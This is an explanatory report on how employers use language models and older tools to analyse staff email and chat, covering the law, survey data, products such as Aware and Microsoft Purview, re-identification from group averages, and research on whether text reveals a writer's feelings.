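# Language-model analysis of employee communications and its effects on workplace power

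## What employers can read, and how the reading was automated

Communications analysis uses software to draw conclusions about employees from the messages they send and receive at work. An employer connects the software to the company's email, chat and meeting records, and it returns a short result, such as a score for a department's mood or a list of employees who seem likely to resign. The newest tools use large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can answer questions written in ordinary words.

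Employers were reading staff email well before language models existed. In a 1999 American Management Association survey of 1,050 members, 27% of the companies checked employees' email, up from 15% two years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Firms Are Monitoring Workers Electronically, Poll Says*. The time it took to read messages limited the practice. A thousand people who each send thirty messages a day produce thirty thousand messages, which would take one reader more than eighty hours at ten seconds each.

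### The records and who holds them

Email leaves a copy in the sender's mailbox and in each recipient's, on a system the employer runs or rents. Chat programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams add channels, which are group conversations open to a team or a whole company, and direct messages between two or a few people. Direct messages are hidden from most colleagues but stored in the same company account as the channels. More recently, software has begun to transcribe meetings, so remarks that once went unrecorded can now be searched. According to the trade news site HR Dive, the data Teams collects includes messages, shared files, recordings, transcripts and a record of which meetings each worker attended.

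The records employers can read now include questions typed into a workplace AI assistant. According to Microsoft documentation cited in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), the company's Copilot assistant copies each prompt and answer into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. Illingworth says there is no proven case yet of an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into such a tool.

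A software company usually stores all this in an account the employer controls. Employees can log in, but the employer's administrators decide how long to keep messages, who may export them and which outside programs may connect.

In the United States, a private employer may generally read what passes through a work account. The main federal statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, prohibits intercepting messages and breaking into stored ones. It exempts access that the system's provider authorizes and interception that one party has consented to. An employer with its own mail server can rely on the first exemption. An employer that has announced its monitoring can usually rely on the second, because staff who keep using the system are taken to have agreed. An attorney who spoke to HR Dive called this a "notice" rather than a "consent" approach to privacy, and said that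 a passage in the employee handbook or on the login screen can serve as the notice. Labor law and some state statutes narrow this permission.

Employees can easily miss this kind of notice. In a Glassdoor survey cited by HR Dive, more than a third of respondents were not sure whether their employer monitored them. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, says in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) that people on a work-issued machine should expect some monitoring.

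### What goes in and what comes out

Content is what a message says. Metadata is who sent it to whom, when and how often. The same email supplies both:

- Content: "I can't cover another weekend. Can we talk about staffing?"
- Metadata: an analyst wrote to her manager at 11:40 on Sunday night, her fourth late message that week.

Metadata can reveal long hours or a shrinking circle of contacts without anyone opening a message, and some managers consider collecting it milder than reading content. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, and the software company HiBob surveyed more than 2,000 bosses about monitoring people who work from home. About 24% accepted observing when and how staff send email, "but not content", to spot a risk of burnout, while 39% accepted no data collection at all. Excluding content protects staff less than it seems to, because the address alone reveals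 a good deal when someone emails a union organizer or a cancer clinic.

A second distinction concerns the result. Individual output names a person, and aggregate output describes a group:

- Individual: "J. Ortiz: negative tone in 40% of messages this month."
- Aggregate: "Customer support, 85 people: negative tone up from 12% to 19% since the new schedule."

Software produces aggregate results by analyzing individual messages, so the employer could often get individual results by changing a setting or a contract. Group size also matters, because an average for a team of three comes close to an individual result when the manager knows all three people.

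When a tool names individuals, it also matters how often it is wrong about them. Precision is the share of people a tool flags who have the trait it looks for. If a tool flags 20 employees as planning to resign and 5 of them are, its precision is 25%.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the trait is. Suppose that 50 employees in a company of 1,000 plan to resign, and that a tool catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everybody else. It flags 40 people correctly and 95 incorrectly, a precision of about 30%. Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 plan to resign. The same tool, no worse than before, flags 8 correctly and 99 incorrectly, and its precision drops to about 7%. In general, if *b* is the share of people with the trait, *h* the share of them the tool catches and *f* the share of the others it wrongly flags, then

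precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

An employer therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that a tool catches 80% of leavers without knowing the other two numbers. Errors matter less in aggregate output because they partly cancel in an average, unless they all run in the same direction.

### From word lists to written questions

By 2007, 43% of the companies in another American Management Association survey monitored email. Of those, the Journal of Accountancy reported, 73% used automated tools and 40% assigned a person to read messages. The simplest automated tool is the keyword filter, which compares every message with a list of words or phrases and sets aside the matches. It could check more messages than a human reader because it could search all of the company's mail for a listed word.

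A keyword filter finds only the phrases someone has listed. Ropes & Gray's *Ed McNicholas discusses AI monitoring and corporate compliance* (2023) mentions requests to move a conversation offline as one target of monitoring tools. A filter for "call my cell" catches an employee who makes such a request in those words, but it also catches someone giving instructions to a delivery driver and misses "Not here. Walk at noon?"

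Word-count dictionaries use longer lists. Psychologists sort thousands of words into categories such as positive emotion, negative emotion or certainty, and a program counts how much of a text falls into each. The best-known example is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that James Pennebaker and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In "The launch was great but support is terrible and I'm exhausted", a program might count one positive word and two negative ones among eleven, for a net score of about −0.09. This is a crude sentiment score, a measure of how positive or negative a text is. Such scores could reveal a drift in tone across thousands of messages, even if none contained a forbidden word. The method ignores word order, so a simple count scores "not happy" as positive.

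Classifiers replace the hand-made list with examples. People label hundreds or thousands of messages, for instance as requests or not requests. A program then finds which words and combinations of words distinguish the two groups, gives each a weight, and uses the weights to label messages that nobody has read. This made it possible to find categories for which no one could write a good list. No single word in "Any chance of the figures by Friday?" marks it as a request, but a program given enough labeled requests can recognize the pattern.

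Researchers needed real workplace email to build classifiers for it, but companies do not publish theirs, so much of the early public work uses one collection, from Enron. The American energy trading company filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 amid an accounting fraud. During the investigation, the courts subpoenaed email from most of its employees and the federal energy regulator put the messages online, according to *A survey of statistical network models* (2009). The computer scientist Andrew McCallum bought the collection for a reported $10,000, according to *Entities of Interest* (2021), and researchers used it to train programs that recognized speech acts (whether a message asks, promises or informs), identified people's roles and sorted mail into folders. *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* (2024) reports that Carnegie Mellon University's version contains 517,431 emails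 from 151 employees.

Labeling was slow. Students at Berkeley labeled 1,702 of the emails for one much-used subset, with at least two students reading each email. According to *SARA* (2024), their categories included "purely personal" and "personal but in a professional context". *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) still builds on the collection, partly because the employees were writing to each other naturally. The employees had not agreed to have their emails used for research, and the curators removed some messages only when employees asked.

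The collection also draws most of its messages from a small number of people, mainly senior executives and managers, as *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) points out. A classifier trained on them has learned how senior staff at one energy company wrote around 2001, and there is no particular reason to expect it to work on chat messages between hospital ward staff.

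A language model needs no labeled examples of what the employer is looking for. The user writes a question, the software passes it to the model along with a message or a whole thread, and the model generates an answer. The user might ask, "Does anyone here suggest continuing this conversation where the company cannot see it? Quote the words." A current model will very likely pick out "Not here. Walk at noon?", particularly if it has the ten preceding messages. It can use context and implication, which a word count discards and an older classifier captured only where its training examples covered them.

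The larger change is probably in who can ask questions about employees' messages, and how often. Each new question for a classifier required another round of labeling, so employers had reason to stick to a few standing concerns such as harassment or leaks. Now that processing every message costs little, a manager can ask a language model on Tuesday who sounds unhappy about a reorganization and on Wednesday who has mentioned a competitor.

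Labeling did let developers measure a classifier's precision. They hold back some of the labeled messages, run the program on them and count its mistakes. A manager who types in a new question gets an answer for every message but no count of mistakes, unless somebody labels a sample by hand, and for some questions even that is hard. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) said in October that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat. Anyone can reread a message to check whether it proposes a walk at noon, but rereading does not settle what its writer felt.

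### How common the practice is

The most useful international figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), for which Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The managers reported which of 15 kinds of software their firms used to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 55% reported software that monitors the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails", compared with 8% in Japan and 6% across the four European countries surveyed (France, Germany, Italy and Spain). These percentages appear in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

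The American figure does not mean that language models go through the email of 55% of workers. The item includes phone calls, so a firm that checks only its customer service line counts as a user, and it counts the same whether the tool covers ten people or ten thousand. Nor do the tools have to involve AI, as the OECD notes in its policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

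The gap between countries deserves more weight than the reported level of adoption, since all the managers answered the same question. According to the brief, European firms are less inclined to adopt tools that draw on phone conversations or emails than tools that track working time, and regulation, attitudes and talks with worker representatives may all contribute. Differences in how people answer surveys could also explain some of the gap. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools, a surprisingly uniform result for such a varied economy.

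British estimates of the prevalence of monitoring technology range from 20% to 85%, according to the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring that opened in July 2026. It attributes the spread mainly to differences in definition and scope. In a Chartered Management Institute (CMI) poll of more than 900 managers, 35% reported checks on email content, according to Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025). It is unclear what the 35% is a share of. Only about a third of the managers said that their organization monitored online activity, so the 35% is probably a share of that third, which would put email checks at about 12% of organizations.

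Surveys of workers measure what people believe is happening to them. Hertel-Fernandez (2024) surveyed 1,273 American workers for *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*. Of those who regularly used a computer, phone or tablet for work, 52% said that their employer monitored their use of it, which covers much more than reading messages. Hertel-Fernandez warns that workers can underreport monitoring, because employers often don't have to disclose it, or overreport it, because some workers assume monitoring that does not exist. In a larger American survey from early 2025, cited in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), 17% of employees did not know whether their employer used technology to monitor their performance.

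The 2026 surveys give little indication of how many employers use AI to read employees' messages. The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed more than 300 American executives, in-house lawyers and human resources staff, and 54% said their organization used AI in human resources, which includes much besides reading messages.

Vendors' customer lists are weaker evidence than any of these surveys. HR Dive names Chevron, Delta, Starbucks and T-Mobile as alleged customers of Aware, a company whose software analyzes workplace chat. If the list is right, some very large employers have bought such a tool, but the list doesn't show how many of their employees the tool covers, or whether they bought it to gauge morale or only to keep records for their lawyers.

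## What the products infer and how they do it

Suppose Dana, who works in billing, types "Great, another reorg. Can't wait." to a colleague on Microsoft Teams. The colleague knows she means the opposite. Their employer has connected an analysis product to Teams, and the product processes her message in a series of steps that neither of them sees.

### One message, step by step

The product first copies the message through the chat platform's application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Aware, the chat-analysis company, lists this method in its datasheet for Teams. Aware collects private chats as well as channels and records whether someone has edited or deleted a message, so the joke might stay in Aware's archive even if Dana deletes it. At this point the message carries Dana's account name and the time she sent it.

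Next, the product can match Dana's account to her personnel record. *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, a 2024 CNBC article by Hayden Field, reports that Aware's customers can add details such as employees' age, location, division, tenure and job function. Dana's message is now linked to a 52-year-old with eleven years' service who works in the Ohio billing office. The employer needs these details to compare groups, but they also make Dana easier to recognize even if somebody later removes her name.

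Then the product labels the message. Aware's classifiers label each message's language, sentiment and toxicity and extract keywords. A product built on a language model instead sends the model the text with a written instruction. Gelman and Hastings (2025) used one such instruction on employees' reviews of their employers and published it in *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection*. The model had to return a sentiment score between 0 (completely negative) and 1 (completely positive), its confidence in the score, and an explanation. For Dana's message, a similar instruction might produce "0.20; 0.85; sarcastic remark suggesting frustration with repeated reorganizations", whatever Dana actually felt. The model can do this without her name, but the software around it needs some link between the answer and the sender to file the result under billing.

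The product stores the label, sometimes with its own copy of the message. Microsoft's compliance tool, Purview Communication Compliance, copies every message that matches one of the employer's rules. Employers can keep the copies for one month, six months, one year (the default) or seven years, according to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*.

A mood dashboard then averages Dana's score with her colleagues' and displays something like "Billing: 31% negative this week, up from 18%." An alerting tool instead checks her message against a rule and sends it to a reviewer if it matches. Her joke doesn't break any ordinary harassment rule, but an employer could write a rule that flags hostility to the reorganization.

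Finally, a person decides what to do. A manager looking at the chart might call a meeting about the reorganization, and a reviewer looking at the alert might dismiss it or ask for an investigation. The system can connect the message to Dana at every step before the averaging, and an alert stays linked to her. The chart does not show her, but the stored records behind it usually still include her.

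### What employers buy them for

Mood-reporting products estimate how groups of employees feel about their work or a particular event. Compliance and security products search for messages that break a law or a company rule, and these products are of little use unless someone can eventually identify the senders. Productivity analytics mostly count activity, such as hours in meetings or messages sent at night. Retention analytics estimate who is likely to resign, often by combining several of these records with personnel data.

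In practice, the purposes overlap. Microsoft's insider-risk product, which looks for employees who might steal data or sabotage systems, draws on file activity, "communications sentiment" and resignation dates, according to Microsoft's *Insider risk management overview*. The product uses a low mood and a plan to leave as security signals, whereas a personnel department might treat them as reasons to talk to the employee.

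The scale that Gelman and Hastings gave their human expert put explicit objections to policy, combined with antipathy and a wish to work elsewhere, in the high-risk band. One reviewer, a software developer who wanted more challenging work, wrote that the company paid very well but that no amount of money was "enough". The expert scored this 0.12, a critical threat. The two language models in the study, both since superseded, scored it 0.75 and 0.85, which is low or nominal risk on that scale. The models' scores seem to me to fit a bored developer better, but someone hired to find threats may well agree with the expert.

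### Aware

Most of Aware's customers seem to have bought it for compliance. The company told Field that Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks use it for governance, risk and compliance, and that this work makes up about 80% of its business. Delta said it uses Aware to follow trends and sentiment among employees and to retain legal records. AstraZeneca said it uses only the investigation tool and does not monitor sentiment. Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks and Nestle did not respond, so only Delta, of the seven companies named, confirmed that it tracks sentiment.

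Aware reported holding about 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million employees, and its typical customer had about 30,000 staff. It confirmed that it trains its models on customers' data. When a customer signs up for the analytics tool, the models take about two weeks to learn what is normal for that company. The tool can then report unusual changes.

Aware's two main tools differ in whether they show names. The analytics tool reports sentiment and toxicity for groups and cannot flag individuals, according to Jeff Schumann, the company's co-founder and its chief executive at the time. He gave the example of a chart showing that employees over 40 in one region dislike a new policy because of its cost. The eDiscovery tool, which searches records for investigations, can give a designated person the sender's name when a message falls into a risk category the customer has chosen. Common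 categories include violent threats and harassment, but customers can define others. Schumann said Aware's models do not make or recommend disciplinary decisions.

In its datasheet, Aware claims that its sentiment model "matches the human benchmark" for workplace messages and is three times more accurate than leading alternatives. It attributes this to training on short workplace messages labeled by people, whereas Google and Microsoft trained their models on public text such as tweets and product reviews. It is reasonable to expect some advantage from this, but the datasheet gives no sample size or error rate, so a buyer cannot tell how large the advantage is or how well the human labelers agreed with each other.

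The email security company Mimecast bought Aware in August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mimecast acquires Aware to enhance security and compliance in workplace collaboration tools* (2024). Mimecast (2026) still offers Aware's Search & Discover in a document for the British government's procurement catalogue. Security, legal, personnel or compliance staff can use it to find "specific content and user activity" across Slack, Teams and Zoom.

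### Microsoft's two products

Microsoft's Purview Communication Compliance scans the content of emails, Teams chats and channels, and the questions employees type into Copilot. It can also scan meeting transcripts, a feature Microsoft offers in preview. An employer starts from a template, such as one for offensive language or conflicts of interest, or writes its own policy. Classifiers and keyword lists then flag content that matches the policy.

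Each match is labeled positive, negative or neutral, and Microsoft advises reviewers to look at the negative ones first. For a Teams chat, the reviewer sees up to five messages on either side of the match and can load up to twenty, including messages from colleagues whose own messages matched no rule. Another view lists the sender's matches over the past 30 days and can show a severity level from the insider-risk product.

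Purview replaces names with pseudonyms by default, which Microsoft describes as a way to reduce bias in investigations. This is weaker than anonymity because the system must still link each pseudonym to an employee so that reviewers can send warnings, and the messages themselves can reveal names, as in a reply beginning "Dana, same here." Microsoft also says that the software takes no action until a person has reviewed the message, and acknowledges that the classifiers produce false alarms and have trouble with deliberately disguised spelling.

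AI now helps with that review. Copilot can summarize long conversations for investigators. In 2026 Microsoft expanded an AI agent that sorts insider-risk alerts, and it now shows an employee's role, last working date and earlier alerts. Administrators have to switch it on.

Viva Insights mostly uses metadata. It turns records of emails, meetings, calls and chats into measures of how people spend their time, and it can also display email subject lines and meeting titles unless an administrator blocks particular keywords. It shows three audiences different things:

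- Employees see their own figures under their own names.
- Managers see figures for groups. The employer sets the minimum group size, which must be at least five, according to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*.
- Analysts can get a row of figures for each employee, with a code in place of the email address.

The rows of data that analysts see carry more risk of identifying employees than the charts that managers see. In *Viva Insights Privacy Policies*, a Microsoft employee posting as Jake_Caddes (2023) explained that employers can upload their own personnel fields, which may contain names or enough detail for an analyst to work out who someone is. "Billing, Ohio, eleven years' service" could be enough to identify Dana.

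Employers can let staff opt out. Opting out removes a person's behavioral figures from future row-level results, but not from group figures or queries about meetings. It also does not affect records of how the person uses Copilot.

In November 2025, Microsoft turned the product's behavioral insights off by default for new customers (Microsoft, 2025). But in July and August 2026, it dropped the requirement that managers hold a particular license to see team views of Copilot use, which may let more managers see them.

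### A mood score for a team of six

A manager can learn about one person by comparing two averages, even when a product sets a minimum group size. For example, a dashboard might score mood from 0 to 100, give each employee equal weight and hide groups smaller than five. Dana's team of six averages 62 in May. She transfers out, and in June the remaining five average 70. Both groups are large enough for the dashboard to display their averages.

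The six May scores add up to 6 × 62 = 372. If the other five people's scores have not changed, theirs add up to 5 × 70 = 350, and Dana's score was 372 − 350 = 22. In general, if a group of *n* people averages *A* and the same group without one person averages *B*, that person's score is

*x* = *nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*.

The calculation assumes that nobody else's score changed. Perhaps all six people scored 62 in May, and the other five rose by 8 points in June because the reorganization was over. The manager would see the same two averages and again calculate a score of 22 for Dana, which would be 40 points too low. The manager cannot tell from the averages alone whether the calculation has revealed Dana's real score or produced a false one.

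Filters remove this uncertainty. Suppose Dana is still on the team and is the only member with more than ten years' service. A manager can view May's average for everyone, and then for those with ten years or less. Because both figures are from the same month, the subtraction gives Dana's score exactly, apart from rounding. If the dashboard rounds to whole numbers, the answer can be off by at most 5.5 points.

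Raising the minimum to ten would hide this team, but the same subtraction would still work when someone leaves a team of eleven. Survey products have dealt with this problem for years. Viva Glint, Microsoft's employee survey tool, hides small groups and sometimes a neighboring group too, so that people can't recover a hidden score "using simple math" (Microsoft, *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*). The default minimum is five respondents, which customers can lower to three. Administrators can also enable a protection that stops people from using filters to work out hidden scores (Microsoft, *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports*).

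Another defense is differential privacy, which adds random variation to published figures so that any one person's presence makes little difference to them. Microsoft says that because of it, managers can never identify individuals from the figures Viva Insights shows them. Subtraction magnifies the added variation, which helps. If each average in the example is typically off by 2 points, the estimate of Dana's score is typically off by

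√(6² × 2² + 5² × 2²) ≈ 16 points.

A manager who calculates 22 would still have some reason to think Dana was below the team average. Stronger protection requires more variation, which makes the chart less useful for a team this small.

### Listening and monitoring

Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, argues that employers should distinguish listening from monitoring. He told the trade publication Human Resources Director that employers who listen are open about what they collect, report only on groups and don't punish anyone as a result, whereas monitoring is often secret and often leads to penalties for bad behavior. As an example of listening, he described a company that tells staff it will extract common themes from the question-and-answer chat at a quarterly webinar.

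Granger has a commercial interest in the distinction, since Field lists Qualtrics among Aware's top competitors, but it is still useful. It gives employees three tests to ask about: disclosure, grouping and consequences. The webinar passes all three, but many real systems pass only some. A bank that tells its traders it reads their chats for signs of insider trading is open, but it names people and punishes them. A secret mood chart names nobody but fails on disclosure, and Granger himself warns that collecting data without explaining its use quickly destroys trust.

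A chart that the employer has announced and that shows only groups can still harm individual employees. If executives outsource billing because the chart shows it as the unhappiest department, an employee there can lose her job without anyone having looked at her score. To protect her, a promise not to use the results against employees would have to cover groups as well as individuals.

The distinction also applies to how an employer uses data, and a single archive can support both uses. Aware's customers can chart sentiment with one tool and search for names with another. Granger himself advises employers trying to predict who will perform well or leave to combine behavioral data and metadata, survey answers, and written comments, because each adds something. But a forecast of who will leave is about individuals, so it fails his test unless the employer reports it only for groups. Twenty-six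 Meta employees allege that the company used productivity scores drawn partly from their messages to choose whom to lay off.

Granger advises employers to show first that they act on ordinary survey results, and to collect chat data only after they have earned trust. This seems right, but employees would need a way to check what happens to the data afterwards, and the products described here give that control to administrators.

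### Where the vendor sends the data

Employees also have to trust the vendor. In May 2026, researchers from Northeastern University, Vanderbilt University and the University of California, Berkeley published *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data*, an investigation of nine monitoring programs. They signed up as an employer, set up the programs and recorded what data the programs sent and where it went.

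All nine programs passed identifying details, such as workers' names, email addresses and employers, to outside companies. The researchers counted 121 instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google and the advertising company AppLovin. Of these instances, 76 involved the accounts of managers, the people doing the monitoring. The programs also sent information about online activity, such as device details and pages visited, to 145 outside web domains. Only two of the nine vendors named any recipients in their public documents, and both lists were incomplete.

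The programs were mainly time and activity trackers, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work, according to Northeastern University, so the findings do not show that Aware or Microsoft passes on the contents of workplace chat. Some recipients of the data, such as the payment company Stripe, may have been providing ordinary services to the vendor. The poor disclosure matters beyond these programs, because an employer that relies on a vendor's privacy policy may not know who else receives its employees' data.

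### What the model companies allow

A vendor that builds its product on another company's language model must follow that company's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, prohibit inferring an individual's emotions in the workplace, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. They also prohibit automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. OpenAI includes the emotion rule in its guidance on complying with the European Union's AI Act.

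Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits building or supporting systems that infer a person's emotions, with the same two exceptions. It also bars tracking people's communications without their consent. It exempts "aggregated or anonymized analysis" that does not serve a prohibited purpose. A qualified person must review any model recommendation about a worker's performance or behavior, and the worker must be told that AI was involved.

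On a plain reading, both companies forbid a product that reports "Dana is angry about the reorganization" to her manager. Anthropic's exemption probably allows the chart for the billing department, although the software may have to score Dana's message to draw it. OpenAI's rule has no matching exemption, but it concerns individuals. A vendor could also argue that labeling a message negative describes the text and not Dana's feelings. A security vendor could try to use the safety exception by describing almost any search for disgruntled employees as a safety measure.

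Both companies can cut off customers who break the rules. Violations may be hard to detect when the model receives one message at a time, with no name attached, and the vendor's software later matches the answers to employees. Neither policy applies to an employer that downloads an open model from another developer and runs it on its own computers.

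## Can a message show how its writer feels?

A vendor that claims to label messages and not feelings is drawing a real distinction. People use the word "sentiment" for at least four things, and Dana's message ("Great, another reorg. Can't wait.") could come out differently on each:

- Tone is how the message sounds to a reader. Most readers would hear sarcasm and call it negative.
- Emotion is what Dana feels as she types. She may be angry, or she may be enjoying a joke with a friend.
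- Attitude is what she thinks of her employer. She could like the company and be tired of reorganizations.
- Group mood is how the billing department feels as a whole.

Emotion inference means using a machine to conclude what a particular person feels, although legal definitions vary. Software that labels Dana's message "negative" describes the message's tone. Her manager would need further evidence to conclude that Dana is unhappy.

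Developers usually test a sentiment tool by comparing its labels with those of people who read the same messages. Aware's claim to match "the human benchmark" refers to this kind of comparison. A good result shows that the software labels messages much as human readers do. But the readers do not ask the senders anything, so the test cannot show what the senders felt or what they thought of their employer. A tool that agreed perfectly with its human labelers would also repeat any mistakes they made about Dana.

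Even perceived tone is an unreliable standard. For *Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026), Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues asked 81 computer science students to label 30 statements as positive, negative or neutral, up to four times over the course of a project. The 33 students who did this more than once agreed only moderately with their own earlier labels, with an average kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the changes involved ambiguous statements, so labels for plainly angry or grateful messages are probably more reliable. In an earlier study the paper describes, computer scientists' labels matched the official labels in two widely used datasets only 62.5% of the time.

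### Asking the writers

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' emotion labels with the writers' own. 123 American social media users submitted a total of 729 of their posts and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Six other people and five language models then labeled each post.

The models identified the writers' emotions better than the human readers did, though neither did well. Averaged across the emotions, the writers agreed with 38% of the labels the models assigned (precision), and the models found 50% of the emotions the writers had marked (recall). The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a single number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The models' average F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28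 for those who differed on at least two of these.

The task was harder than most employers would set, since telling joy from excitement is harder than telling positive from negative. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also out of date. But the writers marked the emotions they believed their posts expressed, which may not be the ones they felt, so their feelings could be harder to infer from the text than these results suggest.

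In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun, Kern and colleagues (2020) compared what 185 students said with how they felt. The students wore a small audio recorder and reported their emotions four times a day for a week, which produced 1,579 matched sets of speech and feelings. Counts of positive and negative emotion words, from the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count dictionaries, had no significant relationship with the emotions the students reported.

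People who listened to the recordings did better. Their ratings partly followed each student's ups and downs, with a standardized association of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion, where 0 means no relationship. They could hear voices as well as words, so they might have done worse with text alone. Negative emotion was harder to detect, which is a drawback for mood products because it is the emotion employers most want to find.

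The listeners were also much worse at comparing students with each other. Their ratings of a student's average positive emotion had a correlation of only 0.13 with the student's own reports, and the 0.11 correlation for negative emotion could have been due to chance. A manager who wants to know which employees are unhappy has to make this harder comparison.

Word counts may work better in some settings than in others. *The Language of Well-Being* describes an earlier study of 311 Facebook users in which word counts again failed to track the writers' feelings, although human judges could detect those feelings to some extent. But *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (2022) found that when people felt happier, they used more positive emotion words and fewer negative ones in speech recorded on their phones.

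The largest of these studies is also fairly favorable to the idea that words reveal feelings. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) collected 12,285 short recordings from 934 young adults in the United States, who rated their own emotions at the same time. Software then predicted the ratings of people whose recordings it had not trained on. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal (how activated the person felt) and 0.24 for sadness.

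With a correlation of 0.37, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the software would correctly pick the more content of two recorded speakers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For sadness, it would be right about 58% of the time. This could be useful to a psychologist studying thousands of people, but it is a poor basis for a conversation with one employee about her mood.

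Koch and colleagues had also asked the participants to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings. Dana's messages are mostly about invoices, so they probably contain less emotional information. But unlike the researchers, an employer has years of messages from the same person. Koch and colleagues suggest that models adapted to individual speakers could improve the predictions.

*I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (Kaur, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) compared employees' facial expressions, rather than their messages, with the feelings they reported. Software classified the expressions of 15 employees at a technology company for one day while they kept a diary of their feelings for each half hour. The main expression it detected matched the diary 35.4% of the time. The match rose to 58.6% when the researchers changed how they summarized the expressions and added information about what people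 were working on. The study was small and analyzed no text, so it can't be used to judge how accurate a chat tool is, but it suggests that software needs to know what employees are doing before it can interpret their expressions.

### Tests on developers' messages

Many software developers discuss their work in public, which gives researchers real workplace text to study. The tests below compare software with human labelers, so they cover only the tone of a message and not how its writer felt.

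Early attempts to detect sentiment in developers' messages gave poor results. In *On Negative Results when using Sentiment Analysis Tools for Software Engineering Research* (2017), Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues examined general-purpose tools that had been trained on product and movie reviews. The tools' results differed so much that researchers could reach different conclusions depending on which one they used. Researchers then built tools specifically for developers' text, but *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* (2021) reported that these could also produce contradictory results. Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues tested 14 tools on ten collections of messages for *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025) and found that performance still depended on which website the messages came from.

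In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026) gave the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo a short instruction and tested it on seven collections of text. Its F1 score, averaged over the sentiment categories, ranged from 0.52 on comments about programming interfaces to 0.90 on messages from Gitter, a chat service for developers.

The Gitter result looks the most relevant to an employer, but that collection has only 201 messages, all either positive or negative. Neutral messages matter because much of what people send at work is like "Attached is the March file." On the four collections with a separate neutral category, F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.73.

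Saifullah, Azmain and Hye (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*, tested GPT-4o-mini on messages from software developers. Without further training, it correctly identified the sentiment of 85% of posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, 72% of comments from the code-sharing site GitHub and 67% of comments from Jira, a program for tracking tasks. About 79% of the Stack Overflow posts are neutral, so a program that labeled every post neutral would score nearly as well there. On Jira, the model found only 54% of the negative comments.

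Training on labeled examples raised accuracy to 93% on GitHub and 98% on Jira. On Stack Overflow it reduced accuracy to 13%, because the retrained model classified almost every post as negative. On a dashboard, that failure would be indistinguishable from a sudden collapse in morale, but someone who checked a few dozen messages by hand would catch it quickly.

These models are well behind current ones, which very likely label tone better, but better models will not remove every error. Alfayez and Binkhonain traced most of the mistakes to subjective human labels and to "polar facts", which are factual statements about something good or bad. "The server crashed twice overnight" describes a bad event, but the engineer who wrote it may be calm. Whether "negative" is the right label depends on whether the employer is asking about the event, the tone or the engineer's feelings.

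### What the words leave out

Sarcasm has long been a problem for sentiment tools, and researchers have sometimes excluded it from their tests. Obaidi and colleagues removed sarcastic entries from one GitHub collection before their 2025 test. This is a sensible way to compare tools on ordinary text, but the results are a poor guide to sarcastic messages like Dana's.

A current language model is more likely to miss an employee's sarcasm when a product sends it one message at a time. Sending the whole conversation would help, but it would also mean analyzing more of what the employee's colleagues wrote.

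Some context is not in the archive. Two colleagues may greet each other every Monday with "Still not fired?" because of something that happened at lunch three years ago. Outsiders can also miss feelings that are obvious to the writer. One participant in Li and colleagues' study posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked it as expressing love, excitement and optimism. It was one of the posts whose labels the readers and models largely failed to match.

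Politeness causes errors in the other direction. When a support agent writes "So sorry to hear that! Happy to help!" forty times a day as part of the job, a high sentiment score mostly measures how well the agent follows the house style. Li and colleagues found that many posts their writers had marked as neutral contained emotional language. Employees also have reasons to sound cheerful when writing to a manager, and if they ask an AI assistant to soften a complaint, the complaint will have the assistant's tone.

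An employee's attitude to the employer is even harder to read from tone. A nurse who writes "I'm furious that we're short again, these patients deserve better" is angry, but may be one of the most committed people on the ward. A colleague who writes "All good, thanks!" may be planning to leave. To validate a measure of attitude, a vendor would have to ask employees what they think of the company, make it safe for them to answer, and compare their answers with the scores.

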